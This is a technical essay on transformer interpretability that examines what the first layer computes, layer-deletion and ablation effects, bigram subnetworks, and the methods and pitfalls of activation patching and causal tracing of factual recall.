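| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join neighbouring tokens into words and names | early attention heads favour nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | build up the meaning of each token in its context | a simple classifier can best tell word senses apart in the middle layers |
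| Prediction ensembling | turn that meaning into candidate next tokens | from about halfway, intermediate predictions become less spread out |
| Residual sharpening | remove unlikely candidates | MLP units that lower the scores of particular tokens become common near the end |

Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may contribute to more than one stage. They also note that the pattern is an average, so individual tokens may follow other paths, and that their study does not explain why models differ.

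The table in their paper also lists the catastrophic effect of deleting layer 0 as a sign of detokenization. This fits awkwardly with their description of layer 0 as a function of the current token only, because such a layer could not join tokens. If the description is right, the damage from deleting layer 0 is evidence of a step before detokenization.

### What a missing layer does to the next one

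Deleting a layer removes its computation and gives the next layer an input unlike any it received in training. The second effect should be far worse for layer 0 than for a middle layer.

In the earlier example, where the embedding has norm 1 and layer 0 adds a perpendicular vector of norm 20, deleting layer 0 gives layer 1 an input with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to its usual input. If a middle layer adds a perpendicular vector of norm 10 to a stream of norm 50, deleting it gives the next layer an input with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to its usual one. This difference in mismatch alone could make layer 0 look unusually important, even if its computation were no more important than any other layer's.

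The length of the stream also matters. Normalization removes it from layer 1's input, but layer 1 adds its output to the unnormalized stream. If that output has norm 6 and is perpendicular to the stream, it normally turns the stream by about 17 degrees. Without layer 0, the stream is much shorter, so the same output turns it by about 81 degrees, and the error carries over to every later layer.

Work on pruning, which removes layers to make models faster, supports the idea that mismatch causes some of the damage. *Prune&Comp* (2025) reports that every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B lengthens the stream, with the largest increase, over 70%, in the early layers. Compensating for the missing length was enough to improve the pruned models. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rescaling each entry of the stream separately also lowered perplexity.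 *Ghosted Layers* (2026) fills each gap with a fitted linear map.

Perhaps the clearest sign of mismatch comes from Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, who deleted various layers from Qwen3-8B and measured the increase in perplexity:

| Layers deleted | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 17 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 6.6% |
| 7 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 1 and 2 | 423% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 112% |

Deleting layers 1, 2 and 3 did much less damage than deleting only layers 1 and 2, so layer 3 must have made things worse when it ran on a kind of input it never received in training. Much of the 423% therefore reflects how the remaining layers processed this unfamiliar input, not just the loss of layers 1 and 2.

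The result for layer 6 points to another problem with judging a layer's importance by the damage from deleting it. Layer 6 is probably the layer that makes the first token's vector extremely long in Qwen3-8B. If so, deleting it removes the massive activations that many later attention heads depend on, and the 74% may have little to do with how the layer processes ordinary tokens.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

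Deleting a layer is a zero ablation, because it replaces the layer's output with zeros. Lad and colleagues chose this method so that they could compare their deletions directly with their swaps. The usual alternative, mean ablation, replaces the output with its average over many tokens.

The output of layer 0 for token t is μ + dₜ, where μ is the average over all tokens and dₜ is the part specific to t. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only dₜ. If μ is long, the residual stream therefore keeps roughly its normal length and direction under mean ablation. This makes damage from mean ablation better evidence that dₜ matters than damage from zero ablation.

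Layer 0 is a difficult case even for mean ablation. If μ has norm 15, the embeddings have norm 1, and all are perpendicular to one another, then adding μ to the embeddings of two different tokens gives vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Layer 1 would receive almost the same input for every token. The predictions would probably collapse, partly because μ is so much larger than the embeddings.

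A more direct test of the extended-embedding account would replace layer 0's output for each token with that token's average output over many contexts. This would keep the vector's length and direction and the token's identity, and remove only what the layer gathered from other positions. If the model still worked well, layer 0 would be close to a second lookup table.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, did replace missing layers with their average outputs, though for a different question. Removing two nearby layers usually does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, and this remained true with the averages in place. They conclude that the extra damage comes from lost computation. So mismatch does not explain all the damage, at least for the layers this finding covers.

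Su and colleagues also repaired pruned models with linear maps. For the sets of layers that their best method removed, perplexity was about four times higher without the repair than with it. This does not prove that mismatch caused the difference, since a linear map can also do some of the missing layers' computation. The repair cannot be used when layer 0 is removed, because it adjusts the MLP output of the layer before the gap, and layer 0 has no layer before it.

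### Sensitivity in other models

Later studies also found that the beginning of the network is fragile, but the fragile part often extends beyond layer 0. Su and colleagues divided four models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-14B, into groups of two layers and called a group critical if removing it more than doubled perplexity. Each model had three to five critical groups, usually the first ones. Llama 3.1 8B had three, which together make up six of its 32 layers. Because the first group contains both layer 0 and layer 1, these results don't show which of the two matters more.

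Layer 0 stands out more sharply in GPT-2 Medium. Garcia copied one layer's weights over those of a neighbouring layer and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs, but 2.60 for layers 0 and 1. Unlike deletion, this test leaves a working layer in every position. But Garcia tried each pair in both directions and reported the larger divergence, so the 2.60 could come from running layer 0 twice rather than from losing it.

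*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that deleting any layer in the first half of GPT-2 small caused almost complete degradation. In Llama 3.2 3B, the effect on the output scores was 100% in the early layers, 35% to 38% in the middle layers and about 5% in the late layers. Because the effect is at or near its maximum in many early layers, these results can't show whether layer 0 matters more than the others.

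How well a model tolerates the removal of other layers also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that deleting a single layer could sharply reduce scores in mathematics and programming. The depth of these sensitive layers varied between models, and some early layers of Qwen2.5-7B could be removed with little effect. Next-token agreement is a more lenient test than these tasks, because one wrong token can make a long calculation fail.

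### A small subnetwork that predicts from one token

Deleting layer 0 shows what a model cannot do without it. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) instead asked how little of a model is enough to make bigram predictions, the simplest useful kind, which use only the current token to guess the next one. They searched GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters for small sets of weights that make these predictions when every other weight is zero.

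The search never changes the weights themselves. It learns a mask, which decides which weights to keep:

1. Give each weight its own adjustable number m, starting at 0.
2. Convert m into a factor between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(m/T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), and multiply the weight by it.
3. Run the masked model on text and adjust the values of m to reduce the loss.
4. Divide the temperature T by 1.001 and repeat.

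As T falls, each factor moves towards 0 or 1. If T starts at 1, a weight with m = 0.05 has a factor of 0.51 at first and 0.999 after 5,000 steps. Training took between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, after which nearly every weight was clearly either kept or removed.

The loss has two parts:

Loss = CrossEntropy(bigram distribution, masked model's prediction) + λ · (average of the mask factors).

The first part rewards accurate bigram predictions, and the second penalizes keeping many weights. A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The mask covers the attention and MLP weights but not the embedding tables or normalization gains.

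Chang and Bergen compared each subnetwork with the true bigram distribution by computing the correlation r between their surprisals. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to it. The best subnetworks reached correlations between 0.961 and 0.987 across eight models. The full models reached only 0.58 to 0.74 because they also use the earlier context.

Accuracy levelled off at about 10 million weights regardless of model size. Much smaller subnetworks did nearly as well, and Chang and Bergen used these for most of their analysis. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those available, gave a correlation of 0.959. In GPT-2 large, 0.10% of the weights gave 0.946.

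### Where the subnetwork lies, even without training

The MLP of layer 0 contains more of these weights than any other component, which fits the idea that layer 0 processes each token on its own. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork is in MLPs and 17.9% in attention. Most of the attention share is in the value and output matrices rather than the query and key matrices. Bigram prediction has little need for queries and keys because it doesn't depend on earlier tokens.

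The subnetwork spreads out as training goes on. After 4,000 of Pythia 1B's 143,000 training steps, 500,000 weights were enough for a correlation of about 0.949. At the end of training, the same number of weights gave 0.919. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused these weights for more complex predictions.

However, the subnetwork is also concentrated in the first MLP when the model is untrained and its weights are random, so the concentration can't be something the model learned. Chang and Bergen suggest that it follows from the architecture and the prediction objective, possibly because early layers receive larger gradients. Gradients also train the mask, so the search may favour the first MLP regardless of what that MLP computes.

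They then tested which parts of Pythia 1B have to be trained for the search to succeed, this time with no penalty on the number of weights:

| Version of Pythia 1B | Correlation with bigram surprisals |
|---|---|
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of random blocks between trained embedding tables | 0.986 |
| Subnetwork of an entirely random model | 0.896 |
| Trained embedding tables with nothing between them | 0.628 |
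| Trained embedding tables with one fitted linear map between them | 0.936 |

Pruning random blocks produces a bigram subnetwork about as good as one from trained blocks, as long as the embedding tables come from the trained model. Choosing which of 800 million random weights to keep is evidently a powerful form of training. The tables hold much of the information about which token follows which, and the blocks only need to supply a suitable transformation between them. Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore weak evidence about what layer 0 has learned.

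It also doesn't show that the full model makes a bigram prediction at layer 0 and then refines it. Chang and Bergen explicitly avoid this claim. A fitted linear map can extract good bigram predictions from Pythia 1B's raw embeddings, before any block has run, so finding such predictions after layer 0 would not show that layer 0 made them.

### Removing the subnetwork

Better evidence that the trained model uses these weights comes from removing only them. When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork, prediction error increased drastically. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights from each component, which had almost no effect on the error.

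They also trained masks to imitate the full model instead of the bigram distribution. When very small, these "optimal" subnetworks made predictions closer to the bigram distribution than to the full model's predictions. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork used for comparison made up 0.93% of the weights but contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The overlap was weaker in GPT-2 small, at 14% and about 7 times chance. Removing a bigram subnetwork harmed the model about as much as removing a slightly larger optimal one.

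These controls rule out that any equally small set of weights would matter as much, but they do not match the sizes of the individual weights. If the mask tends to pick unusually large weights, removing them would do more damage than removing random ones, regardless of what they compute. Removing weights from the first MLP also changes the input to every later layer, so the mismatch problem applies here too.

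Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large produced only line breaks when Chang and Bergen sampled from it at a temperature of 0.30. This is compatible with the high-entropy predictions that Lad and colleagues saw after deleting layer 0. A low temperature strongly favours the most likely token, so a model with widely spread predictions can still repeat the same one. If one token has a probability of 10% and 90 others have 1% each, a temperature of 0.30 raises the first to 96%.

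### How far layer 0 rotates the stream

Chang and Bergen also measured how layer 0 changes the stream in the full models. They recorded the vectors of 128,000 tokens after each layer and fitted two matrices per layer. The first converts the vectors back into the token embeddings, and the second converts them into the final states, from which the model makes its predictions.

Chang and Bergen then used each matrix's eigenvalues to measure how much it rotates vectors. An eigenvalue can be a complex number, a + bi, whose size represents stretching and whose angle represents rotation. For example, a matrix that turns every two-dimensional vector by 60 degrees has eigenvalues 0.5 ± 0.87i, with angles of ±60 degrees, while a matrix that only doubles every vector's length has the eigenvalue 2, with an angle of zero. They took the median of the absolute angles, which lies between 0 and 180 degrees.

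| | Rotation to the embeddings | Rotation to the final states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, before layer 0 | 0.0° | 70.5° |
| GPT-2 large, after layer 0 | 56.2° | 46.3° |
| Bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M, before layer 0 | 0.0° | 68.5° |
| Bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M, after layer 0 | 47.0° | 34.5° |

The first value is zero by definition, since the vectors before layer 0 are the embeddings. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, layer 0 alone removes 24 of the 70.5 degrees between the embeddings and the final states, or about a third.

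These angles describe one transformation fitted to all tokens, so they can't be compared with the angle by which a single token's vector turns. They also omit changes in direction caused by uneven stretching. For example, a matrix that keeps the first entry of a vector and multiplies the second by 10 turns (1, 1) by 39 degrees, but both of its eigenvalues have an angle of zero.

Chang and Bergen interpret the rotation as a move from representing the current token towards representing the next one. Random subnetworks of the same size rotated the stream much less, but in the larger models they contain so few weights that the vectors pass through almost unchanged. This comparison therefore doesn't test what adding a long vector in an arbitrary direction would do. Such a vector could bring the stream closer to the final state without predicting anything, because the final state is a sum that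 includes everything layer 0 wrote. In GPT-2 small, layer 0's contribution to that sum is modest, since the stream is about eight times longer at the end than after layer 0, but a fitted matrix can amplify even a small component.

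## How patching at one token position works

Some of the damage from deleting layer 0 may come from the mismatch this creates for later layers. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing an activation with one from the same place in the model, computed on a slightly different text. If the prediction changes to suit the other text, the new activation contained information about the difference between the texts.

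### The procedure

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses a suitable pair of prompts. The first is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. The second prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", and the model then gives "John" the higher probability. Each prompt has 15 tokens, including a start token, and only the eleventh token differs.

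With the John-gives prompt as the source and the Mary-gives prompt as the target, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the target prompt and record the prediction.
3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one position, overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
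4. Score how far the prediction has moved towards that of the source run.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions.

The two prompts need to line up token by token. If one name had two tokens and the other had one, every later word in the prompt with the longer name would shift one place, and a patch could copy the vector for "gave" over the vector for "the". In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) chose a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without writing out its reasoning first, partly because the reasoning would have disturbed this alignment.

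Each patch takes one run of the model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so patching the stream before layer 0 and after every layer, at all 15 positions, takes 13 × 15 = 195 runs. That takes little compute, but patching every MLP unit separately would take a lot. *Attribution Patching* describes a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients. According to TransformerLens, this works well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for large ones, such as the residual stream.

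### The restoration score

A common way to score a patch starts from the logit difference. Logits are the model's raw scores for each token, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Here the logit difference is

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

It is 3.34 in the source run, so "Mary" is about 28 times as probable as "John", and −3.20 in the target run. The restoration score is the share of this gap that the patch closes:

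score = (LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_source − LD_target).

If a patch raised the logit difference to 1.70, the score would be (1.70 + 3.20) / (3.34 + 3.20) = 0.75. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the same normalization. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. A negative score means the patch made the target's answer even more likely relative to the source's.

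A score near one half is ambiguous, because a patch that only damaged the model, bringing the logit difference between the names to 0, would also score 0.49. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this and recommend checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately.

### The trivial case and the grid

Suppose the patch replaces the whole residual stream at the eleventh token before layer 0. The stream there contains only the token embedding and, in GPT-2, a position vector that is the same in both prompts. All the other positions already match, so the patched run is identical to the source run and the score is exactly 1, regardless of how later layers process the token.

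Several other scores also follow from the architecture when the prompts differ in one token:

| Position of the patch | Depth | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The differing token | before layer 0 | 1 | the patch turns the target prompt into the source prompt |
| Any earlier token | any | 0 | its vector cannot depend on a later token |
| Any later token | before layer 0 | 0 | its embedding is the same in both runs |
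| The last token | after the last layer | 1 | the prediction depends only on this vector |
| Any token except the last | after the last layer | 0 | nothing uses the vector any more |

These values are useful for catching errors in the code, but they don't show how the model works. The grid values between them are informative because they show the depth at which patching the differing token stops working and the position where patching starts to work instead.

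At first, all the information about the differing token is at its own position. Once attention heads have copied the useful part to later positions, a patch at the original position comes too late, because those positions already contain the target's version. The score therefore falls in the original position's column and rises in the column that received the information.

The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* runs GPT-2 small on "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex" and on the same prompt with "Carroll" in place of "Hart". Patching at the surname's position has an effect through most of the network. Around layer 10, and to a lesser extent in the layers before and after it, the effect moves to the last position. In a two-layer model, the same change happens in layer 1. When the prompts differ in the first "Alex" instead, the two-layer model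 moves the information to the surname's position in layer 0 and to the last position in layer 1.

If the prompts differ only in their last token, the score is 1 at every depth, because the information that differs starts at the position that makes the prediction and stays there.

A column of high scores shows where the information is, but not what the layers do to it. *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) points out that patching the whole stream copies everything the model has written at that position up to that layer, so the patch cannot identify which sublayer is responsible. If no later position has copied anything important yet, the score at the differing token would be 1 whether layer 0 transformed the embedding completely or left it unchanged. A drop in the score after layer 0 would be evidence that attention in that layer had moved useful information to later positions.

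### Patching one sublayer and the effect of length

To find out which component wrote the information, a researcher can replace just one sublayer's output and leave the rest of the stream as it was in the target run. The size of the resulting change in the stream depends on the lengths of the vectors that add up to it.

Take the earlier example, in which the embedding has norm 1 and layer 0 writes a vector of norm 20. Let e_S and w_S be the embedding and the write in the source run, and e_T and w_T those in the target run, all perpendicular to one another. The source vector after layer 0 is e_S + w_S. Replacing only the write gives e_T + w_S, and its cosine similarity with the source vector is

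(w_S · w_S) / ‖e_S + w_S‖² = 400 / 401 ≈ 0.9975.

Replacing only the embedding term after layer 0 has written its output gives e_S + w_T, the source embedding plus layer 0's output for the target. Its cosine similarity with the source vector is 1 / 401 ≈ 0.0025, so the next layer would receive almost exactly the target vector. It would receive almost exactly the source vector if only layer 0's output were replaced.

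The effect of patching the embedding depends on whether the patch comes before or after layer 0. If it comes before, layer 0 computes its write from the new embedding, and everything is restored. A patch after layer 0 leaves in place the long write that the layer already computed from the target token. The same change to the same vector can therefore score 1 before layer 0 and close to 0 just after it.

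If the write is r times as long as the embedding, the two cosine similarities are r² / (1 + r²) and 1 / (1 + r²). They are 0.90 and 0.10 when r = 3, and both 0.50 when r = 1. For ordinary tokens, r may not be 20, and it should be smaller in models such as Gemma, which have longer embeddings.

Real vectors are also not all perpendicular. The writes for two names probably share a large component. Suppose this component has norm 15 and the remaining parts are perpendicular. The unpatched target vector then already has a cosine similarity of 0.561 with the source vector. Replacing the embedding term raises it only to 0.564, while replacing the write still raises it to 0.9975. A high cosine similarity is therefore meaningful only when compared with its value before the patch.

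Cosine similarity also doesn't measure restoration, because a later sublayer could respond only to the few directions that contain the embedding. This seems unlikely to matter much in GPT-2 small, since subtracting the raw embedding after the first MLP hardly changed the model's average loss.

Vector length also makes it hard to compare sublayers at different depths. If a late sublayer writes a vector of norm 20 into a stream that then has norm 200, replacing that vector gives the patched stream a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with the source vector, under the same assumptions. This gives layer 0 a large advantage in any sweep over MLP outputs. Zhang and Nanda, who patched windows of five layers at once, saw large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL. They set these effects aside because the first MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task. A high score for this MLP may mean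 only that it writes the token's identity in a form that the rest of the model depends on.

A patch to one sublayer also leaves other routes open, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the bypass in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. When a researcher patches the layer 0 MLP at the eleventh token, the bypass includes the target's small-norm embedding, to which the patched output is added, and the attention heads at later positions that have already used this embedding in layer 0. The embedding itself may hardly matter, but what the heads copied from it could still favour the target's answer.

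### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

So far the patches have restored the source run's behaviour in the target run. A researcher can also copy in the opposite direction to see whether the patch breaks the behaviour. The two experiments can give opposite results, even though they seem symmetrical.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two idealized arrangements. In an AND arrangement, the behaviour needs both component A and component B. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough. If the output is 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 when it does not, patching A alone gives:

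| Arrangement | Effect of restoring A | Effect of breaking A | Breaking minus restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both needed | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either A or B enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A and B each add half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the last column the interaction, and prove that its size is limited by how much the patched component differs between the runs, how much the bypass differs, and how sharply the later computation curves. In the trivial case the bypass doesn't differ, so the interaction is zero and both directions give the full effect. Deeper in the network, other positions contain information about the differing token, so the two directions can give different results.

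The difference can be large. For one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, restoring changed the logit difference by 2.575, while breaking changed it by 0.294. Across all the heads of GPT-2 Medium, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.15 when the prompts differed in all their names. In a subject–verb agreement task, where a single word changed between singular and plural, the correlation was as high as 0.996.

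Another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples resembles what the first blocks may do with split words. In an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a layer 0 head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP unit in layer 1 responds to the combination. Restoring the unit's output in a run on random words brings back "Prize". Restoring only the head's output does not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still missing. Breaking any one of these parts stops the circuit from producing "Prize".

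Someone who only restored activations would find the layer 1 unit but miss the layer 0 head, even though the unit's saved output depended on that head. But patching the whole stream at the position of "Peace" would fail before layer 0, when the stream contains only one of the two words, and succeed after layer 0, when it contains both. A jump like this can show the depth at which a model joins several tokens.

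### Choosing what differs between the runs

Patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre tests where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation tests where it handles the language. Likewise, patching layer 0's output changes the part specific to the token but not the average that all tokens share. This avoids the main difficulty with deleting layer 0, but the test cannot show what the average is for.

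Even within one sentence, the results depend on which tokens researchers change. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences like the one about John and Mary. When they changed only the repeated name, they missed at least two of the three name mover heads. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, they found all three with nearly every version of the method.

The main alternative to swapping tokens is to add random noise to their embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did. The noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings' entries. If those entries average about zero, the noise vector is about three times as long as the embedding, and the noisy embedding has a cosine similarity of about 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with the original.

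The noise may not hide the token very well. GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600, so an embedding whose entries have a typical size of σ has a length of 40σ. The noise has a component of only about 3σ along any one direction. A matrix could still pick out the original embedding fairly easily, so the noise probably disrupts the model mostly by producing vectors the model never saw in training. Consistent with this, Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than usual.

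Adding noise is especially problematic for studying early layers. Zhang and Nanda found that head 10 of layer 0 in GPT-2 small, which normally helps detect that a name has appeared twice, seemed to make the model worse under noise, and its normal attention pattern largely disappeared. They suggest that noise affects such heads most because these heads receive the noisy embeddings directly. Noise also changed later heads. The name movers usually gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58, but under noise they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping the names instead of adding noise preserved the attention pattern, with the names' roles reversed.

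The two methods can also identify different layers as important. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times higher than token swaps did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), token swaps gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps wherever suitable pairs exist. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) advises repeating the experiment with several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary.

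### Choosing the metric

Researchers also measure patching effects by the probability of the right answer, its rank, or the KL divergence between the patched and source predictions. The choice can change the apparent depth of an effect. If there are only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −5 to −3 increases the probability from 0.7% to 4.7%, while raising it from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 27% to 73%. Both changes add 2 to the logit difference, but a plot of probabilities would make the layer responsible for the second look much more important. In a test on GPT-2 Medium, Heimersheim and Nanda found that a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appeared as a sudden jump in probability, while the answer's rank jumped at about layer 15.

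The metric can change which token position looks most important. Zhang and Nanda compared patches at the last token of a subject with patches at its middle tokens. With noise, the total effect at the last token was 1.74 times that at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured logit difference. With token swaps, the ratios were 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

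Measuring a patch's effect by probability also tends to miss components that lower the right answer's score. In tests with swapped names, the source's answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the target run, so no patch could reduce that average by more than 0.03. The measure missed one of the two heads that reliably lower the scores of names.

Logit difference avoids these problems and isn't affected by components that raise both names' logits equally. Its main weakness is that it can improve only because the wrong answer's logit fell. KL divergence compares full output distributions, so it is useful when there is no obvious pair of answers, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

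Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once to get a clearer signal. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak therefore reflects the combined effect of the whole window and can exaggerate how concentrated the effect is.

### Sufficient, necessary and backup components

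If a patch restores the behaviour, the patched activation is sufficient for it, given the rest of the target run. If a patch breaks the behaviour, the original activation is necessary for it, given the rest of the source run. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes researchers who restore a behaviour with one set of components and then call that set "the" mechanism, since another set might restore it equally well.

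A component can be sufficient but not necessary, or necessary but not sufficient, even when every activation is realistic. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this in a simplified model. The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its outputs in the two runs, while the effect of deleting it depends on its output in one run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) raises a separate problem with patched activations, discussed below.

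Suppose three components each add 5 to the logit difference in the source run and 0 in the target run, and the rest of the model always adds −3. The logit difference is then 12 in the source run and −3 in the target run. Restoring any one component in the target run raises the logit difference to 2 and changes the answer, so each component is sufficient to change it. Breaking any one component in the source run lowers the logit difference to 7 but leaves the answer the same, so no single component is necessary for it.

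Some components take over only when others fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one such backup head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Breaking that head alone reduced the logit difference by 0.05, but breaking it after they had broken the name mover heads reduced it by 0.31. Backups make the original components look less important than they are, though they usually don't hide the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, leaving about 30% visible.

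Whole layers can be redundant as well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) passed a name's representation through only selected layers, while the skipped layers received activations for a different name. For most of the facts they tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at least two different sets of layers were each enough to retrieve the fact.

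A patch with no effect is hard to interpret, because the activation might work only together with another that the patch did not restore, or a backup component might have taken over its role. The simple rule in *PatchLens* (2026), that the relevant information must be elsewhere, does not account for these possibilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining restoring patches with ablations, control patches of unrelated activations, and prompts that were not used to find the effect.

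### Activations the model would never produce

Patching uses real activations, but it can combine them in unrealistic ways. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, all the natural vectors lie within a circle of radius r, with coordinates measured from its centre. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r). This vector is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the circle even though each coordinate is within its natural range.

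Replacing one sublayer's output creates a vector that mixes two runs, such as e_T + w_S, the target's embedding plus the source's write. The mismatch is small after layer 0 if the write is much longer than the embedding, and it can be larger in later layers. Replacing the whole stream at one position avoids the problem at that position, because the model produced the entire vector in the source run. When the prompts differ only in that position's token, the vector also fits the text before it. The remaining mismatch is with later positions, which may already contain information about the target's token.

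An unrealistic vector is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a route that the model never normally uses and that happens to produce the expected answer. To test whether researchers could detect this problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four models, where they stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. In a pronoun task, two common measures of how far a patched vector lies from real ones did worse than chance at identifying the patches that had worked through a planted route.

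Liu and Chen then looked for the problem in unmodified models by limiting later MLP units to the values they take in normal runs. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal values. In Qwen2.5-7B the share reached about 30% in one test. But that test searched for an effective direction to patch and excluded the directions the model normally relies on. Copying a complete vector involves no search, so it gives less opportunity to find an abnormal route. The check cannot detect routes in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

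## Where patching restores facts, names and sentence roles

Most patching experiments on whole sentences are about facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should continue with "Seattle", and a researcher can patch each position at each layer to locate the information behind that answer. The high scores usually occur at the last token of the subject, here "Space Needle", in the early and middle layers, and at the final token of the prompt in the late layers.

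### Two regions in a factual sentence

Meng and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and called their version of patching causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly and added noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the original run and measured how far the probability recovered:

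| What they restored | Where the effect peaked | Rise in probability | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream vector | subject's last token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 0.47 |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | subject's last token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points | 0.35 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | subject's last token | 1.6 points | 0.09 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | final token, around layer 32 | 8.0 points | 0.43 |

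(The paper's appendix gives a smaller rise for the first row, 6.5 points.)

At the subject's last token, the MLPs matter much more than attention. Attention matters more at the final token, which must receive the information from the subject. Meng and colleagues restored ten sublayers at a time because restoring single ones had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that the information builds up over many layers. The wide windows and the noise tend to make peaks higher, so the contrast between the rows is more reliable than the individual scores.

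These averages also hide differences between facts, since the best layer to restore evidently varies. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token gave an average score of 0.47 at layer 15, compared with 0.60 when the best layer was chosen separately for each prompt. However, picking the highest of many scores always inflates the result somewhat.

Part of the rise in the score towards layer 15 probably comes from collecting the pieces of the subject's name, not from recalling the city. For a single-token subject, the score at its position would be exactly 1 before layer 0, but most subjects have several tokens. GPT-2 XL splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so restoring only "le" before layer 0 leaves the rest of the name noisy. A few layers later, attention has added information from "Space" and "Need" to the clean vector at "le", so copying that vector restores more.

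The most important token sometimes comes before the last one. When the model predicted the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows". When it predicted where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which suggests that it based its answer on the French title instead of retrieving any facts about her.

The two regions also appear in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, which has 44. In these models, attention in the first layers has a larger effect at the subject's last token than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that the attention weights in these models may store some of the facts, or that a model with fewer layers has to gather the subject's name within one or two layers.

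### What the early layers add to a name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the vector at the subject's last token contains. They multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of these tokens that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. This rate rose through the layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions.

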